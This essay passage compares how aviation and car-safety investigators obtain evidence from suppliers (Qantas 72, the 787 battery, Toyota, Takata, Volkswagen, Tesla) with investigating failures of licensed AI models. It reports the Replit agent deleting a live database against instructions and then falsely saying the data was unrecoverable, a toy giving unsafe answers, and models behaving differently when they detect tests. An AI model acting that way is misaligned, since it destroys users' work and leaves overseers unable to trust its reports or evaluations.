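Commercial failures have usually left much less evidence. In July 2025, a coding agent sold by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes without permission, and he posted about the episode publicly as it unfolded. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but it could. Replit had built its agent largely on Anthropic's Claude models.

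Lemkin could see his conversation with the agent and the damage. Replit was able to log the system prompt, the full text sent to the model and the commands the agent ran. Anthropic had the training records and, depending on the contract, perhaps a temporary copy of the prompts. The public accounts do not establish whether Lemkin's instruction was still in the text the model received when it deleted the data. If the agent software dropped the instruction from a long session, the fault was Replit's. If the instruction was there and the model ignored it, other companies' agents built on the same model might do the same.

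Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' development and live databases. This was a sensible fix that would limit the damage whichever explanation was correct, so Replit could protect its customers without finding out the right explanation or telling anyone what it was.

When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had panicked. News outlets widely repeated the remark, but the remark is weak evidence because, in both AISI's and Anthropic's experiments, a model's answers about its conduct often did not match what it did.

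The second failure involved Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the company FoloToy sold with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG reported that in its tests the bear told its listener where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its answers tended to get worse as conversations grew longer.

PIRG had only black-box access. FoloToy controlled the instructions given to the model and any filter between the model and the loudspeaker. OpenAI ran the model and could have checked any prompts it still stored. FoloToy withdrew the toy for a safety review, then put it back on sale. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's account for breaking its rules, so while the suspension lasted, FoloToy could not have used that account to replay the failed conversations and find the cause. Neither company's public statements settled whether the instructions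 were too weak, a filter was missing or GPT-4o itself became less careful in long conversations. The last explanation would have mattered to every other toymaker using the model.

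## How do aircraft accident investigators get evidence from component suppliers?

Nobody has publicly established whether the licensed model was at fault in the Replit and Kumma failures. Knowledge is similarly divided in aviation, where an airliner contains equipment from many companies and the maker of a part usually understands it better than the airline does. But aviation investigators depend less on those companies' goodwill, because laws and an international treaty give them access to flight recorders, the makers' engineers and reports of earlier failures.

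### Flight recorders

Large airliners must carry crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores conversations and other sounds. Regulations list the measurements the data recorder must capture, so investigators start with a basic record of the flight that doesn't depend on what a supplier chose to save.

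The flight recorder captures signals that components send to each other, but little of what happens inside them. Many components store fault messages in their own memory, and investigators may need the maker's equipment to read them.

Recorder data can also be misleading. In 2013, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a battery fire on a Boeing 787. According to its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the aircraft's recorders kept storing old values for some measurements after the source stopped sending valid ones. These "stale" values looked genuine, and separating them from the valid data delayed the investigation.

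### What Annex 13 adds

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for investigations that involve several countries. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring technical advisers from the companies concerned. A country that provides information, facilities or experts at the lead investigator's request may also appoint a representative. A component maker's home country can join the investigation this way, even if it had no part in designing the whole aircraft.

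Accredited representatives can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence, attend tests of components and comment on the draft report. In return, they must hand over any relevant information they have, and they may not reveal the investigation's progress without the lead country's consent. If the lead country rejects their comments, they can have the comments printed with the report.

A foreign supplier's government takes part in the investigation, so investigators don't have to approach the supplier alone. The country leading the investigation relies on that government's help because it usually can't compel a company abroad to produce its records.

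### The US party system

In the United States, the NTSB admits companies as "parties" to an investigation. Under 49 CFR 831.11, a party must be an organisation whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and that can supply qualified technical staff. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has a right to take part. The NTSB decides whether to admit anyone else and can remove a party that breaks the rules.

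The regulation doesn't let lawyers, insurers' representatives or anyone who represents people claiming damages take part in the investigation. A manufacturer can therefore send its engineers but not its lawyers, and injured passengers and bereaved families can't send their own experts.

NTSB staff lead the working groups in which the parties' engineers collect and test evidence. The engineers must report what they learn to the NTSB's investigator in charge before sharing it with outsiders, though they may tell their own company what it needs to know to prevent another accident. Each party can propose conclusions, but the NTSB alone writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. In 2024, after a Boeing executive gave journalists non-public details about a door panel that blew off a 737 MAX, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from that investigation.

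US law also bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This makes cooperating less risky for a company, although the NTSB's rules allow courts to admit the separate factual reports its staff write.

### Reporting failures before an accident

Another US regulation, 14 CFR 21.3, requires the holders of certain FAA approvals to report dangerous failures of their products. These include fires caused by faulty equipment, toxic gases in the cabin and faults that interfere with control of the aircraft. A holder must report within 24 hours of determining that such a failure has occurred, so a company that takes longer to determine this has a later deadline.

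The duty to report faults to the FAA applies to the company that holds the approval, such as for the design of a whole aircraft or for a particular part. A subcontractor working under another company's approval does not have this duty, but the approval holder must have a process for its suppliers to report defective parts they have already delivered. Information about a fault may therefore have to pass through several companies before it reaches the FAA.

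### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, weaker drop followed less than three minutes later, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

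The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which calculate its speed, altitude and movement from sensor readings. Northrop Grumman, a US company, made them, and Airbus made the computers that used their data to control the aircraft. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the investigation with help from the French and US accident investigators, Northrop Grumman, Airbus and Qantas.

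The recorders showed that one unit began sending short spikes of false values two minutes before the first drop. The most important were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight computers are designed to push the nose down.

The computers compared the readings from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two readings suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Then they accepted the next reading without the usual check. A single spike did no harm, but if a second was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it. On this flight, one such spike read 50.6°. The computers averaged it with the normal reading from the second unit, got 26°, and pitched the nose down. Airbus confirmed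 in simulations that spikes of the recorded size could produce the movement.

### Testing the unit at its maker's plant

Engineers removed the faulty unit at Learmonth before downloading data from the aircraft's other systems. The unit went to Northrop Grumman's plant in Los Angeles, where it stayed in quarantine until the three countries' investigators, the two manufacturers and Qantas agreed on a test plan. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), all of them attended the first tests, and Australian or US investigators supervised the later ones wherever possible.

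To protect the evidence, the plan left tests that might alter the unit until last where possible, so nobody opened its covers until the electromagnetic interference tests were complete. When a test needed checking, the engineers tried it first on another unit with the same hardware and software. They also verified that the faulty unit still contained the correct, uncorrupted software.

The unit's own fault memory contained no fault messages from the flight, and some routine entries were missing too. The other two units had recorded problems with the data they received from it, and those records were the best evidence stored in any of the three.

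Extensive testing did not reproduce the fault. The investigators inferred from the pattern of false values that the unit's processor had sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. An altitude, for instance, could reach the flight computers labelled as an angle of attack. The investigators could not identify the trigger. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration, temperature and radio interference unlikely. The remaining possibility was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but they had too little evidence to confirm it, and testing the units at a suitable facility was not feasible.

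The rarity of the failure helps explain why the tests found nothing. The same unit had failed in this way once before, in 2006, which makes two failures in about 30,000 hours of operation. If that was its true failure rate, the engineers would have had to run it for about 45,000 hours, or five years without a break, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault again.

The supplier's component records also had gaps. The only other unit known to have failed in this way contained processor components from the same or adjacent production batches. More than 8,000 units of this model were in service, and nobody could tell from the records how many had similar parts. The ATSB also found that equipment makers generally learn about a problem only if an airline sends them the unit. Airlines record other faults in their own databases, usually without noting which unit was involved.

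### Fixing the computers without finding the trigger

Airbus could make the aircraft safe without knowing why the unit had failed. Eight days after the accident, it gave airlines a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved in this way. When the other unit failed on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then redesigned how its computers handled the angle of attack, and Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009. At Airbus's request, Northrop Grumman improved the unit's ability to detect that it was sending bad data.

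The investigators had more difficulty explaining how the weakness had got into the flight computers. Airbus had introduced it in 1991 or 1992 while correcting another problem. Almost 20 years later, they had too little information to determine exactly why Airbus's checks had missed it. They could still examine the design, so they could recommend better checks for future systems.

Investigators from France, where Airbus is based, wanted the ATSB to classify the American manufacturer's failure to foresee the fault as a continuing safety issue. The ATSB declined because it lacked evidence that the company's method of analysis was deficient, but it printed the French objection in an appendix.

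### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The lithium-ion battery that started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, was on fire. Boeing had delivered the aircraft less than three weeks earlier. On 16 January, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in Japan, and aviation authorities grounded the 787 fleet.

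Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design the system that contained the battery. Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to design and make the battery, and GS Yuasa bought the monitoring electronics from another company. Boeing approved the choice of GS Yuasa. The companies agreed that each would keep its own intellectual property.

Boeing and the FAA were parties to the investigation. Thales and GS Yuasa took part through Annex 13, as advisers to the French and Japanese investigators, but engineers from all three companies worked together. The NTSB's *Airworthiness Factual Addendum Testing* lists staff of Boeing, Thales, GS Yuasa and Japan Airlines as members of the same group.

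The main danger was that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells could overheat it and set off the others. Each company had information about that danger, but none of them recognised it before the fire:

| Organisation | What it tested or checked | What it passed on | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa | Drove a nail through one cell of a development battery in 2006; also ran overcharging and external short-circuit tests | Test results, and a failure rate based on about 14,000 industrial cells | Its scans of finished cells could miss metal debris and wrinkles in the cell's layers |
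| Thales | Audited GS Yuasa in 2011 and 2012 | Boeing's specifications to GS Yuasa; test and audit results to Boeing | The manufacturing process could create such defects |
| Boeing | Reviewed the tests and inspected a battery at GS Yuasa in 2010, but did not audit the company before the fire | A safety assessment for the FAA | A short circuit in one cell could set off the others |
| FAA | Reviewed the safety assessment and approved the test plan, but did not audit GS Yuasa before the fire | Certification of the aircraft | The plan needed a test of whether overheating would spread |

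### How one test became an assumption

In GS Yuasa's nail test, the punctured cell heated up and released smoke. The surrounding cells also got hotter but released nothing. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa concluded that a short circuit would not spread. However, GS Yuasa had run the test only once, on an early version of the battery, at a typical temperature for the aircraft's equipment bay rather than the battery's maximum of 70°C. It had also left the battery's case ungrounded, although the case would be grounded on the aircraft.

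When the NTSB and the testing company UL repeated the experiment at 70°C, all the cells overheated, even without grounding. Japanese investigators tested three batteries. Overheating spread in the two that were grounded and connected to a charger, one of them at only 30°C, but not in the ungrounded one. GS Yuasa's result was therefore correct for its test conditions, but Boeing had applied it to untested ones.

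Boeing's safety assessment did not state or justify this assumption, so reviewers at Boeing and the FAA had little reason to question it. The three companies told the NTSB that other nail tests had been done, but no documents about them were available, so investigators couldn't check whether those tests supported or contradicted the assumption.

The estimated failure rate had a similar weakness. Boeing expected a 787 battery cell to release smoke or gas about once in 10 million flight hours, because none of GS Yuasa's 14,000 industrial cells had failed in service. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the cells would be used in industry and on an aircraft. In the first 52,000 flight hours it happened twice, almost 400 times the expected rate. Two failures are too few to give an exact rate, but the gap is far too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

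There had also been two warnings. In 2006, a development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger, and in 2009 a cell released its contents during a test of the whole electrical system. The companies suspected an internal short circuit both times. They changed the design to prevent improper charging, and the FAA knew about both events. The neighbouring cells did not overheat in the 2009 failure, which seemed to support the earlier nail test, although the test had not been designed to answer that question.

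### Tracing the fire

The flight recorder helped investigators locate the first cell to fail. It showed the battery's voltage falling, recovering once and falling again. In laboratory tests, a cell produced the same pattern when a short circuit melted one set of metal connectors inside it. One set had melted in cell 5, while cell 6 had two melted sets and lay at the centre of the worst damage. The NTSB narrowed the origin to these two cells but could not determine which had failed first.

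Investigators could not find the cause of the short circuit because the fire had destroyed too much of the evidence. The aircraft had not recorded the voltage or temperature of individual battery cells. The NTSB recommended that future batteries monitor both and record any readings outside safe limits.

Investigators at GS Yuasa's factory saw welding throw off metal particles near open cells and the layers inside cells buckle as workers flattened them by hand. GS Yuasa scanned the finished cells, but at a resolution too low to show many of their internal features. The NTSB never received the scanner's exact settings. It concluded that the manufacturing process allowed defects that could cause short circuits, but did not claim that one had caused this fire.

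As with the Airbus computers, engineers could reduce the danger without knowing what had triggered the failures. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA allowed modified 787s to fly again in April 2013, 19 months before the NTSB adopted its report. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014) quoted a critic who wanted a proper analysis of the root cause, while Boeing told the newspaper it remained confident in the aircraft's safety.

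### Do companies investigate themselves?

The companies with the most useful knowledge may also have the most to lose. Their engineers can suggest which tests to run and which explanations to rule out, while the people suing them have no expert taking part in the investigation. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the NTSB commissioned from the US research organisation RAND, warned that manufacturers and airlines facing lawsuits over an accident had a conflict of interest that could damage the investigation or public trust in it. RAND recommended that the NTSB strengthen its own facilities and bring in more outside experts, for example from universities and government laboratories, but did not propose abolishing the party system.

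The Qantas investigation partly supports the usual defence of the system, that only the makers know their products well enough, because the tests relied on Northrop Grumman's specialised equipment and its knowledge of the unit's circuits. The battery investigation suggests that this defence goes too far. The NTSB used UL, the battery specialists TIAX and several government laboratories, and they found wrinkles in the cells that GS Yuasa's scans had not detected. These outside experts still needed GS Yuasa's cooperation to get access to its batteries and factory.

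The French investigators' comments on the 787 report show how a supplier's interests can enter the discussion. Relying partly on tests by Thales, which had been responsible for supplying the battery, the investigators argued that the NTSB had not ruled out very fast electrical disturbances from the aircraft. This would shift suspicion from the battery to the rest of the aircraft. The argument may still have been right. The NTSB had cited flight tests that showed no abnormal disturbances, but the French investigators said the test equipment could not detect disturbances that fast.

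Who writes the conclusions also matters. In March 2014, a joint Boeing and FAA team that had reviewed the whole aircraft, not just the battery, reported that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective processes for finding and correcting problems. Boeing also supplied much of the evidence for the NTSB's investigation, including more than 40 tests, but did not write its findings. Eight months after the joint team's report, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and that the FAA had failed to notice.

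### What would carry over to licensed AI

The procedure for testing the Qantas unit would suit a licensed model well. The model provider could preserve the exact weights and settings before anyone changed anything. The provider, the deployer and an independent investigator could then agree on the order of tests and try them first on a separate copy. METR and Redwood had much less control over their review at OpenAI.

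In some ways a model is easier to preserve and test than an aircraft part. A failure doesn't damage its weights, and a copy is identical to the original, whereas two electronic units with the same part number can contain different components. Investigators can also run many copies at once. Reproducing the Qantas fault on one unit might have taken five years, but a provider could quickly run the 30,000 or so replays needed to reproduce a fault that appears in one refund request in 10,000.

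A hosted AI model is harder to secure as evidence than an aircraft part. The part stays where it is until someone removes it, so investigators can lock it away and check its software. The deployer of a hosted model has no copy to preserve, and the company that runs the model can update or withdraw it remotely, perhaps before the deployer has noticed the failure. The deployer also can't verify which version it was using unless someone has provided model version attestation.

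Aviation investigators also have legal powers that most investigators of AI failures lack. The NTSB can demand records and issue subpoenas, and Annex 13 gives it a way to seek evidence from suppliers abroad. The UK AI Security Institute could study Anthropic's model so closely because Anthropic agreed to it. Some researchers have proposed an accident board for AI, but a national board would still need other countries' help when the model provider is foreign.

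Certification gives aircraft investigators written requirements to check a part against. With the 787 battery, they could also trace how Boeing had tried to meet those requirements. Investigators knew that the Qantas unit's readings were wrong partly because they differed from those of two other units. A general-purpose language model has no comparable specification for deciding refunds. The shop has its own refund policy, but the model provider never promised that the model would follow it every time.

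Boeing and Airbus also have bargaining power because they are large customers. They can send auditors to a supplier or ask it to redesign a part, although Boeing did not use that power at GS Yuasa until after the fire. An online clothes shop doesn't have that power, so it is unlikely to get permission to inspect OpenAI's training records or to persuade OpenAI to change a model because of 340 wrong refunds.

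The shop can still do what Airbus did with its flight computers and make its own software tolerate a faulty component. If the payment system rejects any refund for an order more than 30 days old, it no longer matters whether the model misread the date or ignored the policy. This would protect only that shop, and others using the same model would usually have to rely on the model provider to warn them. After the Qantas accident, by contrast, European and Australian regulators made Airbus's emergency procedure compulsory for the airlines they oversaw, including those that had never seen the fault.

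## How do car makers and their suppliers divide the evidence?

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, whereas aviation authorities approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually steps in only after a defect has appeared on the road. Until then, contracts between companies largely determine who holds the evidence about a part, much as they do for a licensed AI model.

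### What a supplier delivers

A tier-one supplier sells complete components or systems, such as an airbag unit or an engine computer with its software installed, directly to a vehicle maker. The vehicle maker specifies what the unit must do and how it connects to the rest of the car, then tests the finished product.

The unit often comes without its source code, the form of the software that programmers write and read. A supplier may sell similar units to competing car makers, and the code could show any of them how to build their own or help a cheaper rival copy the unit. The car maker can test how a sealed unit responds to signals, but it can't easily find out why.

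The shop with the refund assistant is in a similar position, but without a specification of its own to compare the model with.

### The interface agreement

ISO 26262 is a voluntary international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. Its part on supporting processes, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers projects that a customer and its suppliers develop together. The two sides record their roles in a development interface agreement. According to training slides from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, it should include:

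- a safety manager at each company
- the activities each company will carry out, and the people or departments responsible
- the documents and other information they will exchange
- the safety targets for the part
- the supporting processes and tools.

The same requirements apply between the supplier and its own subcontractors. The standard also covers production and service, when each company should tell the other about safety problems it discovers.

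The agreement shows an investigator which tests and analyses should exist and which company should have them, so a missing document is noticeable. Such a list could have helped the investigators of the Boeing 787 battery when three companies told them about nail tests that nobody could document. But the agreement doesn't guarantee access, because it can let a supplier keep a detailed analysis and hand over only a summary.

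ISO makes an exception for some off-the-shelf products, including software libraries. One way to qualify is to develop the product as a "safety element out of context", which Semiconductor Engineering describes as a component whose final use is not fully known at delivery. The supplier has to assume how customers will use it, and each customer must check that those assumptions hold in its own car.

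A general-purpose language model fits this description better than that of a made-to-order part. A model provider could, for example, state that it assumes the customer's software limits what the model can pay out. If the refund assistant then overpaid, an investigator could check whether the shop had set such a limit. But a language model has far more possible uses than an engine chip, so no list of assumptions would cover them all.

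### Who has to report a defect

Under § 573.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a US vehicle maker is responsible for safety defects in its vehicles, including defects in parts it bought from suppliers. Under § 573.3, who must report a defective part to NHTSA depends on how many vehicle makers use it. If only one does, a report from either the vehicle maker or supplier counts for both. If several do, the supplier must report the part and each vehicle maker must report the vehicles that contain it.

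The supplier's separate duty is valuable because the supplier may be the only company that can see a pattern. Suppose five car makers buy the same part, and chance alone would produce an average of half a failure a year at each of them. A car maker that sees two failures in a year may reasonably put them down to bad luck, since chance would produce two or more about once in 11 years. If all five see two in the same year, the supplier sees ten, compared with an expected average of 2.5. Chance would produce ten or more about once in 3,600 years.

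A company must report a defect within five working days, but only once it has decided that the defect exists. Congress created an earlier warning system in 2000. Until then, NHTSA had relied mainly on consumer complaints and manufacturers' service bulletins, according to its *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*. Under 49 CFR Part 579, large vehicle makers must now send NHTSA quarterly figures on complaints, warranty claims, injuries and field reports. Most suppliers of original parts must report only incidents in which someone died. A supplier with ten returned units and no deaths may therefore know about a pattern without having to tell NHTSA.

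Each shop might dismiss a few late refunds as customers' tricks, but a model provider could also compare complaints from all the shops it supplies. It would need the shops to complain, because a wrong refund, unlike a broken part that goes back to its maker, looks like any other successful request in the host's logs.

### Toyota: a chip that the car maker had not checked

From 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some drivers whose cars had accelerated unexpectedly instead blamed the electronic throttle, in which the pedal sends signals to a computer that controls how much air enters the engine. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate because the agency's engineers had experience with complex software.

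NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) states that the team had "unrestricted access" to the design and source code. According to NASA's software appendix, the engineers read the code for four months in 2010 in Toyota-controlled offices, including one at a law firm, on computers Toyota supplied. They had agreed not to remove the code or design documents. They met Toyota's engineers four times a day, and each evening Toyota sent their new questions to Japan for staff there to work on overnight.

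Engineers from Denso, the supplier that wrote the software, were available too. Toyota had designed the system and specified what the software should do. Denso then did the detailed design, wrote the code and tested its parts. Toyota tested the delivered software as a whole. An investigator tracing a bug to its origin would therefore have needed records from both companies.

NASA found no electronic fault that would explain the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but concluded that this did not rule one out. Drivers had reported unexpected acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles. Toyota had tested complete systems for about 35 million miles, so even if an electronic fault caused every report, Toyota had only about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing one in its tests.

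The cars had also kept very little evidence. The 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored nothing from before a crash. A restart of the main processor took less than a tenth of a second and left no trace in the recorder. NASA could study how the system might fail, but not what the computer had done in a particular accident.

The throttle computer had a second chip that monitored the main processor and ran its own software. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, points out that NASA's reports analyse only the main processor's software. NASA also credited the 2005 Camry with a form of memory protection it did not have. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota and NHTSA, a software expert later testified that Toyota had told NASA by email that the protection was there.

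The monitoring chip was meant to catch failures of the main processor. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), one of the chip's checks could detect that the program controlling the throttle had stopped. It would then close the throttle, but only after the driver had pressed or released the brake.

### What the lawsuit added

In 2007, a 2005 Camry crashed on a motorway exit in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. By the time the case went to trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs' experts had studied the software for much longer than NASA had.

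Toyota agreed to let experts in the wider litigation see its source code, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011). In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), the software engineer Michael Barr describes leading a team of seven from January 2012. They worked in a guarded room and could not take paper in or out. They also reviewed the monitoring chip's source code, which Toyota had never done, according to a copy of Barr's post published by Benjaminson (2014). EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* describes the chip as a third-party part whose software was "unknown to Toyota".

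Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor and the plaintiffs' other software expert, testified about why Toyota hadn't checked Denso's code. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he discusses a 2007 Toyota document that marked several kinds of software inspection "no knowledge at Toyota". He concluded that Toyota could not check the code itself and had no certificate from an independent body that had checked it. He said a car maker in that position should get the supplier's complete review records or hire an outside auditor.

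Koopman had not read the source code either. A federal judge had allowed only 12 of the plaintiffs' experts to see it, and Toyota had opposed adding more. Koopman based his testimony about Toyota's methods on documents and on what others had found.

Barr testified that the failure of one program on the main processor had more likely than not caused the crash. His team had shown in other Camrys that software defects could lead to a loss of throttle control, but Bookout's car had no record of such a failure. The best physical evidence was a 150-foot skid mark, which suggested that she had been braking. Toyota blamed driver error, and its expert testified that no realistic electronic fault explained the crash.

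The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jurors could add punitive damages. Toyota still denies that the throttle system was defective. The jury found Barr's explanation more likely than not, which is a much lower standard than an engineer would want before calling the cause established.

An investigator of a licensed AI product could run into the same gap. A deployer might hand over everything it has and still leave out a filter or routing program that it bought from another company and never examined. The investigator should list every component that can change an answer before accepting a claim of full access. Even full access to a language model's weights, however, would not provide text that the investigator could read line by line, as Barr's team could with the monitoring chip's code.

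The trial also suggests a simpler request, for the model provider's list of known failures, which might help the shop more than a large set of training records. In *Firmware Forensics* (2011), Barr advises lawyers to ask for a software team's list of known faults. According to Koopman, Toyota had no system for tracking bugs in this software. If the provider has no such list, that would be useful to know too.

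### Takata: the supplier's test results

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbag inflators to many of the world's largest car makers. An inflator burns a chemical to fill the airbag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which could deteriorate over years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast, bursting the metal case and throwing fragments at the people in the car. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States, where the recalls cover about 67 million inflators.

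In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice in January 2017, Takata admitted that since about 2000 it had deceived car makers with false and altered test reports, which the car makers relied on when deciding to use its inflators. Takata kept the original results and gave its customers an edited version. An interface agreement would not have prevented this, because the customers would still have received every document they were promised.

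Takata also told NHTSA in December 2014 that the law left the decision about a wider recall to the vehicle makers. In May 2015, under pressure from NHTSA, Takata itself filed four defect reports, which expanded the US recalls to nearly 34 million vehicles. That November, NHTSA fined Takata and said the company had given it selective, incomplete or inaccurate data.

The car makers could find the cause without relying on Takata. They had inflators from their customers' cars, and ten car makers hired the rocket maker Orbital ATK to test the design. In February 2016, Orbital ATK identified a combination of three factors: ammonium nitrate without a drying agent, a case that let moisture in, and long exposure to heat and humidity.

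Model providers publish test results too, but a deployer usually can't see the individual answers behind a score. A shop can protect itself by testing the model on the shop's own refund requests and keeping the results. But it may later lose access to the version that failed, whereas the car makers still had the inflators to test years later.

### Volkswagen and Bosch: one company's code, another's settings

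A diesel engine's computer regulates fuel injection and the emission controls. Bosch supplied this computer and its software to Volkswagen. The software had thousands of adjustable values, and choosing them for a particular car, known as calibration, gave Volkswagen a large part in how the finished product behaved.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured two Volkswagen diesels on the road. One emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although both cars had passed official laboratory tests. The black-box measurements could not show the cause. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected official tests.

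In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked this out from the firmware, which is the software as installed in the engine computer. They had no source code, but on websites for people who modify cars they found technical documents that carried Bosch's name and described the software's functions and variables. With these documents, they could make sense of the machine code.

One function, labelled as if it concerned engine noise, compared the distance a car had travelled since starting with pairs of curves. The curves marked the upper and lower limits of the driving pattern in an official test. While the car stayed between them, the software ran the emission controls as for a test. Once the car went outside them, the software switched to the settings for normal driving, which produced higher emissions.

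Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to look for this function automatically. It found a possible defeat device, a function that weakens emission controls outside official tests, in more than 400 of about 900 firmware files spanning eight years. They also found that a Fiat 500X had a different defeat device, which relied mainly on the time since the engine had started.

Explaining the behaviour required both Bosch's code, which could compare a journey with any set of curves, and the car maker's calibration, which supplied curves that matched the official tests. The firmware combined the two, so anyone with the file and the documents could work out the explanation without help from either company.

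The documents couldn't show who had asked for the function or what each company knew about its purpose, so finding out took prosecutors with legal powers. In 2019, the public prosecutor in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for failing in its duty of supervision, and said the initiative for the illegal functions had come from the car makers' employees.

Licensed models have a similar division between a general product and a customer's settings. A model's tendency to make exceptions might do no harm until a shop uses the system prompt to instruct it to put keeping customers happy above everything else. An investigator would have to test the model and the prompt together, then change each separately. With a hosted model, no single file contains both, and an outsider can't buy a used copy to examine. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as AISI and Anthropic found. This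 can happen without a programmer writing a rule for it, so there may be no specific function for an investigator to find.

### Williston: data that needed the manufacturer's help

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He had been using Autopilot, which steered the car and controlled its speed but required him to keep watching the road. Tesla had built Autopilot using a radar and a camera system from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier.

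The NTSB's 2017 report describes an evidence problem similar to the one facing the deployer with encrypted reasoning. The car had no crash recorder of the kind covered by US rules, but its computer had stored a detailed record of the journey. No commercial tool could read that record, so investigators had to rely on Tesla to convert it into usable measurements.

The converted data showed that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute journey and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The car was travelling at 74 miles an hour and did not warn the driver or brake.

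Tesla said soon after the crash that Autopilot had not noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, but Mobileye said that its system at the time was not designed to respond to vehicles crossing from the side. Mobileye's explanation meant that the same failure could also happen on a cloudy day. The NTSB concluded that the car's systems had not been designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. It also blamed both drivers and criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot while paying too little attention.

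The known limit mattered more than the exact contents of the camera's data in determining who else was exposed. A model provider could help an investigator in the same way by listing the tasks for which it has not designed or tested a model, although no such list could be complete.

The NTSB recommended that the US government define which data automated vehicles should record and have manufacturers make it readily available to investigators in a standard format. A standard format doesn't help investigators if a company withholds the data. This problem arose with the robotaxi company Cruise and in the case that led to a 2025 verdict against Tesla.

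### Who must keep the data when the driving system is licensed?

Many car makers now buy much of their driving software from suppliers. Current rules generally give the data duties to the company that makes or approves the whole vehicle, and leave that company to get what it needs from the supplier.

| Rules | Data | Company responsible | Role of a driving-system supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash recorders, 49 CFR Part 563 | Speed, braking and other measurements around a crash | Vehicle maker | No separate duty; the vehicle maker must secure a way to read the data |
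| NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025 | Reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Each company named in the order | Must report if the order names it |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | When the system was switched on or off or asked the driver to take over; software version | Vehicle maker | The vehicle maker must have suitable arrangements with it |
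| China's GB 44497-2024, in effect since January 2026 | Events and system data from automated driving | Vehicle maker | Supplies what the vehicle maker needs to comply |

The US rule on crash recorders doesn't require a car to have one, although nearly all new cars do. If a car has one, its maker must ensure, "by licensing agreement or other means", that a tool for reading it is on sale. This would have helped at Williston, but only with the basic crash data. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required record before a crash from five seconds to 20, raised the sampling rate from two to ten times a second, and gave manufacturers time to adapt. The record still doesn't include images from the car's cameras or how its software interpreted the road.

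NHTSA's crash-reporting order comes closer to the rule for parts sold to several car makers, because it can bind developers of driving systems directly. Under the 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. The form has a field for the driving system's version, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep that entry out of the published data. NHTSA can then look for a fault common to several car makers' vehicles, but outsiders may not be able to.

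The UN regulation applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the EU and Japan, but not in the United States or China. It comes closest to model version attestation, because an investigator must be able to identify the software that was installed at the time of each recorded event. The vehicle maker must also have arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts and clear interfaces, to ensure that their safety management meets the regulation's requirements. The record lists changes of control and the reasons for some of them. Investigators can use it to establish whether the system was driving, but not why it failed to detect a lorry.

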